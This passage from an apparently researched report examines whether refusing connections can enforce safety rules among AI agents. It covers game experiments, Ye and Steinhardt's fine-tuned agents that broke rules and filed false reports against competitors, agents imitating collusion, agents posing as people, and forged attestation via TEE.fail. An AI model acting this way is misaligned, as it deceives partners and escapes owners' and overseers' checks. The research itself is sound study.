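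Critics of the first experiment also argued that its results might reflect data leakage, meaning that the models had read about such games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the experiment was meant to examine how models behave in a well-established experimental setting, not to show that conventions emerge under any conditions.

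A better test would change the reward for matching and give some agents a reason to prefer their own word. In the original game, an agent earns 150 points more for a match than for a mismatch, and nothing extra for using its own word. Simcoe and Watson call these two rewards the coordination benefit and the private benefit. An agent that earned more than 150 extra points for using its own word should keep it even if nobody else used it. Neither Ashery and colleagues nor Flint and colleagues gave agents such a bonus.

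### When following the rule is costly

In the naming game, an agent gives up nothing by using the common word. The game is therefore a reasonable model of a message format but a poor model of a rule such as waiting for a manager's approval. Games in which agents must give something up to cooperate model such rules better.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used three such games. In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it to a pot, which doubles and is shared equally. Everyone gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But in a group of 64, a player who contributes a unit gets back only 2/64 of a unit from it, or about 0.03. In the second game, half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster, and in the third, players harvest a resource that can run out.

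The researchers had Claude, Gemini and GPT models write strategies, with instructions either to be selfish or to serve the group. They then simulated 512 users who compared results and tended to copy whoever had earned more. In the table, 0% is the lowest total payoff possible in the game and 100% is the highest.

| Game | Total payoff, groups of 4 | Total payoff, groups of 64 | Users with a group-minded agent, groups of 4 | Users with a group-minded agent, groups of 64 |
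|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Larger groups did much worse here, unlike in the naming game, where groups of 200 agreed about as easily as groups of 24. In small groups, chance sometimes puts several cooperators together, and they do well enough for others to copy them. That rarely happens in a group of 64.

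Something similar could happen if the furniture maker heard that a competitor's less scrupulous agent was getting cheaper timber and copied its settings. But the simulated agents were anonymous and couldn't communicate, so none of them could refuse to deal with a selfish one. Willis and colleagues present their results as a warning about risks, not a forecast.

Punishment might change this, but language models don't respond to it reliably. In a public goods game, the chance to punish free-riders raises people's final contributions by about 12 tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that it lowered language-model agents' final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

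The effect also depends on the model. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2025 experiment in which agents decided how much to give one another. When agents could spend resources to punish others, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished too much and lost resources. In another experiment, agents were told to be very bold and vengeful. Cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents that punished cheats were themselves punished, so enforcement can support bad rules as well as good ones.

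Better reasoning doesn't necessarily make agents more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series contributed far less to a public good than some ordinary language models.

An openly agreed rule sometimes did better. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had agents share a renewable resource without telling them how their payoffs worked. Agents could give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, see how successful others had been, and vote on a common rule. A run ended when the resource collapsed, an agent starved or 50 rounds had passed.

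Groups that could neither vote nor learn from others lasted about 16 rounds on average, and those that could only learn from others lasted about 18. Groups that could only vote lasted about 27 rounds, or 38 if their agents started out selfish. Learning from successful agents can spread overuse, because taking the most makes an agent look successful for a while. Gupta and colleagues also found that cooperation declined after they switched off punishment, but they showed this only with simple rule-based agents.

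Even agents trained to follow a rule may abandon it after seeing others profit from breaking it. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) trained eight copies of Qwen3-8B not to collude, then let them watch one another's choices over three rounds. When early collusion succeeded, other agents imitated it, but when it failed, the agents went back to behaving as trained. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), ordinary agents became more antisocial after playing competitive games, especially when their opponents had malicious instructions.

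A group of agents can cooperate at a high rate and still be fragile. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) found that groups with similar levels of cooperation could be cooperating for different reasons, such as shared expectations or agents choosing better partners, and could react differently when adversarial agents joined.

Most of these experiments also told agents their goal or how they were scored. Anagnou and Salge point out that a purchasing agent in real use may have no such score. Its owner might simply ask for a bargain, and the agent might also try to help the seller's agent. How it balances these aims depends partly on its training, which an owner changes by fine-tuning it.

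### Fine-tuned agents among ordinary ones

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) come closest to testing modified agents in a shared system. They fine-tuned copies of an open-weight Qwen model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the later tasks. As a comparison, they fine-tuned other copies on good advice and secure code. They put equal numbers of both kinds in three simulations, where agents advertised products, competed as chatbots or shared a fishery.

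All the agents received the same rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and could report violations. In the first version, any report removed the accused agent, which then lost all future earnings. Agents trained on bad data still broke the rules substantially more often in all three simulations.

They also misused the reporting system. In the advertising and chatbot simulations, they filed many false reports against competitors, and well-behaved agents disappeared nearly as fast as the others. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because removing an agent that overfished left more fish for everyone else. Nobody had trained these agents to use reports this way.

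Checking reports helped, especially when agents lost influence for making false reports, with a larger penalty for each further one. In the chatbot simulation, this method raised the study's score for removing the right agents from 1.10 to 2.39, where 1 is no better than chance. It ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent tested.

The altered agents could use the shared system well enough to turn it against their competitors, so taking part in it didn't make them follow its rules. This counts against the strong claim. But Ye and Steinhardt didn't test the same agents in a setting where the agents had nothing to gain from staying connected, so the experiment can't show whether the threat of exclusion restrained them at all. They also didn't measure how often the agents made formatting errors.

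### What agents do on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where people's AI agents post and reply to one another. *MoltNet* (2026) found that most Moltbook communities had their own recurring kinds of post. When a machine-readable type of post spread through parts of the site, 60 communities discussed it but it did not come to dominate them, and complaints appeared in 30 of those communities.

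*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) looked at posts that told other agents to do something and found that risky instructions were more likely than others to attract replies that warned against them or appealed to a norm. However, *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a study by Riegler and Gautam that found coordinated bot networks on Moltbook and attempts to manipulate other agents.

Warnings are easy to write, and the OpenClaw study had no record of what agents did after reading one. An agent might apologise for a risky instruction and then carry it out. Owners can also tell their agents what to post, so a complaint may reflect the owner's views rather than a norm among agents.

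Anagnou and Salge suggest a way to test whether agents behave well because they reward and punish one another. Researchers could use the logs of a real network to recreate it at a given moment, then run it again with the agents unable to reward or punish one another. If the agents behaved just as well, something else would explain their good behaviour, such as their shared training.

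## Can refusing connections enforce safety rules?

Network effects could enforce a safety rule if an agent that broke it lost its partners. Enough partners would have to recognise the agent, find out what it had done and refuse to connect. By late 2026 agents had a workable way to identify themselves, but partners still had few ways to see how an agent behaved.

### How an agent signs a request

Any program can copy another program's user-agent string, but it can't forge a digital signature without the secret key. RFC 9421, an internet standard from 2024, specifies how to sign parts of a web request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how Web Bot Auth applies this standard to automated visitors. Suppose the furniture maker's agent wants to open the timber supplier's stock page.

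1. The furniture maker creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key, which checks them, in a file at a standard address on its own website.
2. The agent lists the parts of the request it will sign, including the supplier's domain and the address where the furniture maker publishes its key. It adds the time, an expiry time and a code that identifies the key.
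3. The agent signs this list with the private key and sends the signature with the request.
4. The supplier's server downloads the public key from the furniture maker's site and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later visits.
5. The server then serves the page, slows the agent down or refuses the request, depending on the supplier's policy.

Anyone who obtains a copy of a signature that covers only the supplier's domain can reuse it on any page of that site until it expires. An agent can also sign the page's address and, with an extra step, the contents of an order. That step is optional, so the supplier can't assume a valid signature covers the number of boards ordered.

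A valid signature, like a DKIM signature on an email, shows only that the sender holds a key published at a certain address. Meunier and Major caution that it doesn't reveal who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

### Who signs and who checks

On 1 September 2026, Meunier and Major's text was still the first version of an Internet Engineering Task Force working-group draft, but companies were already using the method. *Proof-of-Agentness* describes Cloudflare's programme for signed agents. Akamai, which also protects websites, checks signatures and lets its customers allow, challenge, delay or block each verified agent.

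Agents have been slower to sign. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied at the end of 2025, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, calls voluntary schemes such as Web Bot Auth ineffective because some agents don't identify themselves.

Websites already refuse agents on a large scale. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that refusal was the most common way sites treated agents differently, and that a few intermediaries enforced it for many sites. These intermediaries partly solve the problem of getting enough partners to refuse. Web Bot Auth gives sites no way to share their assessments of an agent, but an intermediary can apply one rule across all the sites it protects.

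Blanket refusal also discourages honesty. An agent has a reason to sign only if a signature improves its chances of getting in. If a site turns away every agent that identifies itself, an agent does better by posing as a person, even if it would have followed all the site's other rules.

### Payments and the manager's signature

Card networks are well placed to act as gatekeepers because most online shops need them to get paid. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. An agent's developer registers with Visa, which vets the agent and lists its public key. The agent signs its requests to a shop, with a tag that shows whether it is browsing or ready to pay. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent and to limits the cardholder has set.

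Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which it announced in September 2025 with more than 60 other organizations, adds a signed record of what the buyer agreed to. If the furniture maker used it, the manager could approve the exact basket by signing it on a phone. The supplier normally can't see whether a person approved an order, but with AP2 a seller or payment company could require that approval by rejecting orders without the signature.

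The manager might still sign without reading, or sign a general instruction in advance that lets the agent buy anything below a certain price. Businesses also often pay for supplies by invoice and bank transfer, which the card networks don't control.

The card networks can detect some misconduct because cardholders dispute charges they didn't authorise. An agent that ordered the wrong goods might attract many disputes, but one that hid from a sales clerk that it was an AI would probably attract none. Akamai presents Web Bot Auth as compatible with A2A, MCP and AP2, so an agent could use all four for one order. As with A2A, long lists of partners don't show how many orders agents place this way.

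### Identity, certificates and reputation

A signature can be traced to a web address, but that may not be enough to hold anyone responsible. Chan and colleagues propose identity binding: checking the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's licence plate, which lets the authorities find the owner without showing the owner's name to every passer-by. A trusted intermediary could hold the identity and release it only when necessary, for example in a lawsuit.

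They want certificates to apply to agent instances, meaning a model together with one user's tools, memory and history. A certificate might state which tools the agent can use, what data it collects and how much it may do without asking. Two copies of the same model could have different certificates. Certifying instances makes sense for modified agents, since the furniture maker's version may behave quite differently from the original, but it would require far more checking than certifying each model once.

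Zou and colleagues' InterSAGE proposal describes an identity card with separate signatures for an agent's developer, code package, operator and deployment. A criminal who broke into the furniture maker's servers couldn't use its card to pass off different code as the certified package. The paper presents a design and leaves performance tests and reports of real use to later publications.

Partners could instead rely on reputation, but an agent with a bad reputation may be able to change its name. Meunier and Major acknowledge that nothing stops an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another. In the example with a thousand agents, a 10% chance of exclusion was enough to deter an agent that stood to lose 9.99 and gain 1. If the agent could return under a new name and lose only 2 in total, the chance would have to exceed 50%. If it would lose less than 1, even certain exclusion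 wouldn't deter it.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that where people can change names freely, a community may have to distrust newcomers to discourage cheating. This makes a new name less attractive to a cheat but is unfair to honest newcomers. Reputation systems also need protection from false reports, which altered agents in Ye and Steinhardt's experiment used to remove well-behaved competitors.

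### How browsers dropped Entrust

On the web, a few gatekeepers already enforce rules by refusing connections. When a browser opens a secure website, it checks a certificate that ties the site's name to an encryption key. A company called a certificate authority issues the certificate after checking who controls the name. Each browser keeps a list of the authorities it trusts and warns the user if a site's certificate comes from an authority that isn't on the list.

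Entrust, an established certificate authority, was found in March 2024 to have issued thousands of certificates that lacked a required detail. Industry rules gave it five days to cancel them, but it delayed, arguing that quick replacement would disrupt its customers. On 27 June, after a pattern of such failures, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. The change took effect in November, and Mozilla and Apple made similar decisions.

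Certificates issued before the cut-off kept working until they expired, so websites had time to change supplier. Entrust began reselling another authority's certificates, and in early 2025 it sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo. Within about a year, a few browser makers had driven an established company out of that business for breaking the rules.

Entrust's certificates were technically compatible with every browser, so this is a case of gatekeepers using a network to enforce conduct. But the conduct was unusually easy to check, because Chrome requires authorities to record certificates in public logs, where anyone can look for errors, and authorities have to explain their mistakes publicly. No such log records whether purchasing agents waited for their managers.

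The system also does little to control what websites do. In late 2020 the Anti-Phishing Working Group found that more than 80% of phishing sites used secure connections. A fraudster can get a valid certificate for a misleading name, because the certificate authority checks who controls the name, not what they plan to do with it.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity tested whether a large site could keep out an agent acting for the site's own customers. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on its public pages, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) says that Amazon refused permission before Comet's release, and that Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon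 recognise and block the assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had obtained from them. The order never took full effect because the appeals court suspended it while considering the case (Jones Day, 2026).

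On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the order. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon. From this, the judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers.

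Amazon challenged the decision, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). That was the latest ruling as of early December.

The ruling doesn't require Amazon to serve anyone's agent. The judges said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). In a footnote, they left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

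Amazon has since relied more on those terms. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September, based on contract law. The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself, but evidently could recognise it some other way. A modified agent that only one firm uses would probably be harder to spot.

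The ruling may also protect the owner of a modified agent less than it protects Perplexity. A furniture maker that runs its own agent on its own computer is both the developer and the user, so it can't say somebody else accessed the site. The court didn't decide whether a user breaks the law by sending an agent to a site that has banned that agent.

For now, a site can legally refuse an agent but may not be able to detect it. Comet, for example, may be hard to detect because it is a Chrome-like browser that uses the customer's own account and internet connection. A timber supplier that tried to block every such agent would have to make its pages harder for people to use and could lose some customers.

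### When the model changes after the check

Even an agent that identifies itself honestly can change after a partner has approved it. The signing key belongs to the agent's owner and isn't tied to the model's weights. If the furniture maker's agent passed a safety test on Monday and the company fine-tuned the model on Tuesday, the agent's signature would look the same on Wednesday. Fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals, even when the training data is harmless. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary scripted program could also use an agent's credentials, so a signature doesn't prove that a model is involved.

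Remote attestation could close part of this gap. Some processors can compute a hash of the software they load and sign it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The timber supplier would compare this hash with that of the certified version. Changing a single weight would change the hash, so the supplier would know the agent was no longer the version that passed the test. The furniture maker could keep its weights private, because the supplier needs only the hash.

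Attestation could also help with rules that are otherwise hidden. Suppose the certified scaffold holds every large order until it receives a signature from the manager's phone. The supplier could check the scaffold's hash to confirm that the program that sent the order included this step.

But a hash doesn't show how a model will behave. Evidence of that still has to come from the test behind the certificate, which can miss problems that appear only in certain situations. Agents' behaviour also depends on their instructions and memory, which change all the time and which the hash may not cover. The owner could even have a certified agent pass on an uncertified agent's decisions word for word.

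The owner may also be able to forge the evidence. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract keys and fake an attestation. A dishonest owner has that access to any machine in its office. Renting a certified machine from a cloud company would make this harder, but then the supplier would have to trust the cloud company.

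### Agents that nobody else will deal with

Excluded agents can still trade with one another. In the example with a thousand agents, each partner was worth 0.01. If 300 agents were excluded but kept trading with each other, each would keep 2.99 and lose only 7. The chance of exclusion needed to deter them would rise from about 10% to about 14%. If 900 agents were excluded, each would lose only 1, which would no longer outweigh the gain from breaking the rule.

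These agents would have no reason to abandon the common format. They could keep using A2A among themselves and still be able to rejoin the main network under new names. The weak claim about formats could therefore hold even if agents split over conduct.

Exclusion can be useful even if it deters nobody. Chan and colleagues point out that restricting an agent's interactions limits the harm it can do. An agent that invents approvals can't place a false order with a supplier that refuses to deal with it. But exclusion protects only those who refuse, and an agent built for fraud will look for someone who doesn't check.

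### The power of gatekeepers

A company that can refuse agents for bad conduct can also refuse them for competing with it. According to Jones Day, Perplexity responded that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling. Constantin reports that Amazon's spokesperson argued that agents buying from other businesses should "operate openly" and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. Both arguments could be right. A shop has fair reasons to want to know who is using a customer's account, and it may also gain if customers have to look at its advertisements.

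The appeals court gave some weight to the risk to competition. According to MediaPost, Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Several civil-liberties groups had supported Perplexity, including the Knight First Amendment Institute, which urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. Mozilla and EleutherAI, a group that develops open models, also supported EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026).

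Open models are at a disadvantage when sites recognise agents by their network addresses. A large developer can publish its own range of addresses, but someone running an open-source agent usually can't. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* therefore recommends signed requests, which don't require an operator to have its own address range. A domain and a pair of keys would be enough for the furniture maker.

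This makes it cheaper to prove an identity, but a site can still decide to admit only agents from companies it knows. Certification could be worse for small developers, because OpenAI could easily afford a $50,000 test that a firm with one purchasing agent could not. If each fine-tuned version needed a new test, the expense would fall mainly on those who modify models. It would be cheaper to certify a common scaffold with an approval step and let owners change the model inside it, but the model's own behaviour would then go unchecked.

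The treatment of certificate authorities by browser makers suggests some limits on gatekeepers' power. Browser makers publish their requirements, and much of the discussion of failures is public. Entrust had several months' notice, and its customers could buy certificates elsewhere. When an intermediary blocks an agent, however, the developer may not even learn which rule the agent broke. Public rules, reasons for each refusal and a way to appeal would reduce the risk of abuse, but a dominant company would have little reason to offer them unless customers or regulators demanded it.

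Some safeguards don't need a gatekeeper. Chan and colleagues note that tools for human oversight and for undoing an agent's mistakes are useful even if few others adopt them. The furniture maker could hold large orders for a manager's approval and agree with its regular suppliers on a one-hour right to cancel. Both would help the next time its agent ordered too much oak, whether or not other firms had similar safeguards.
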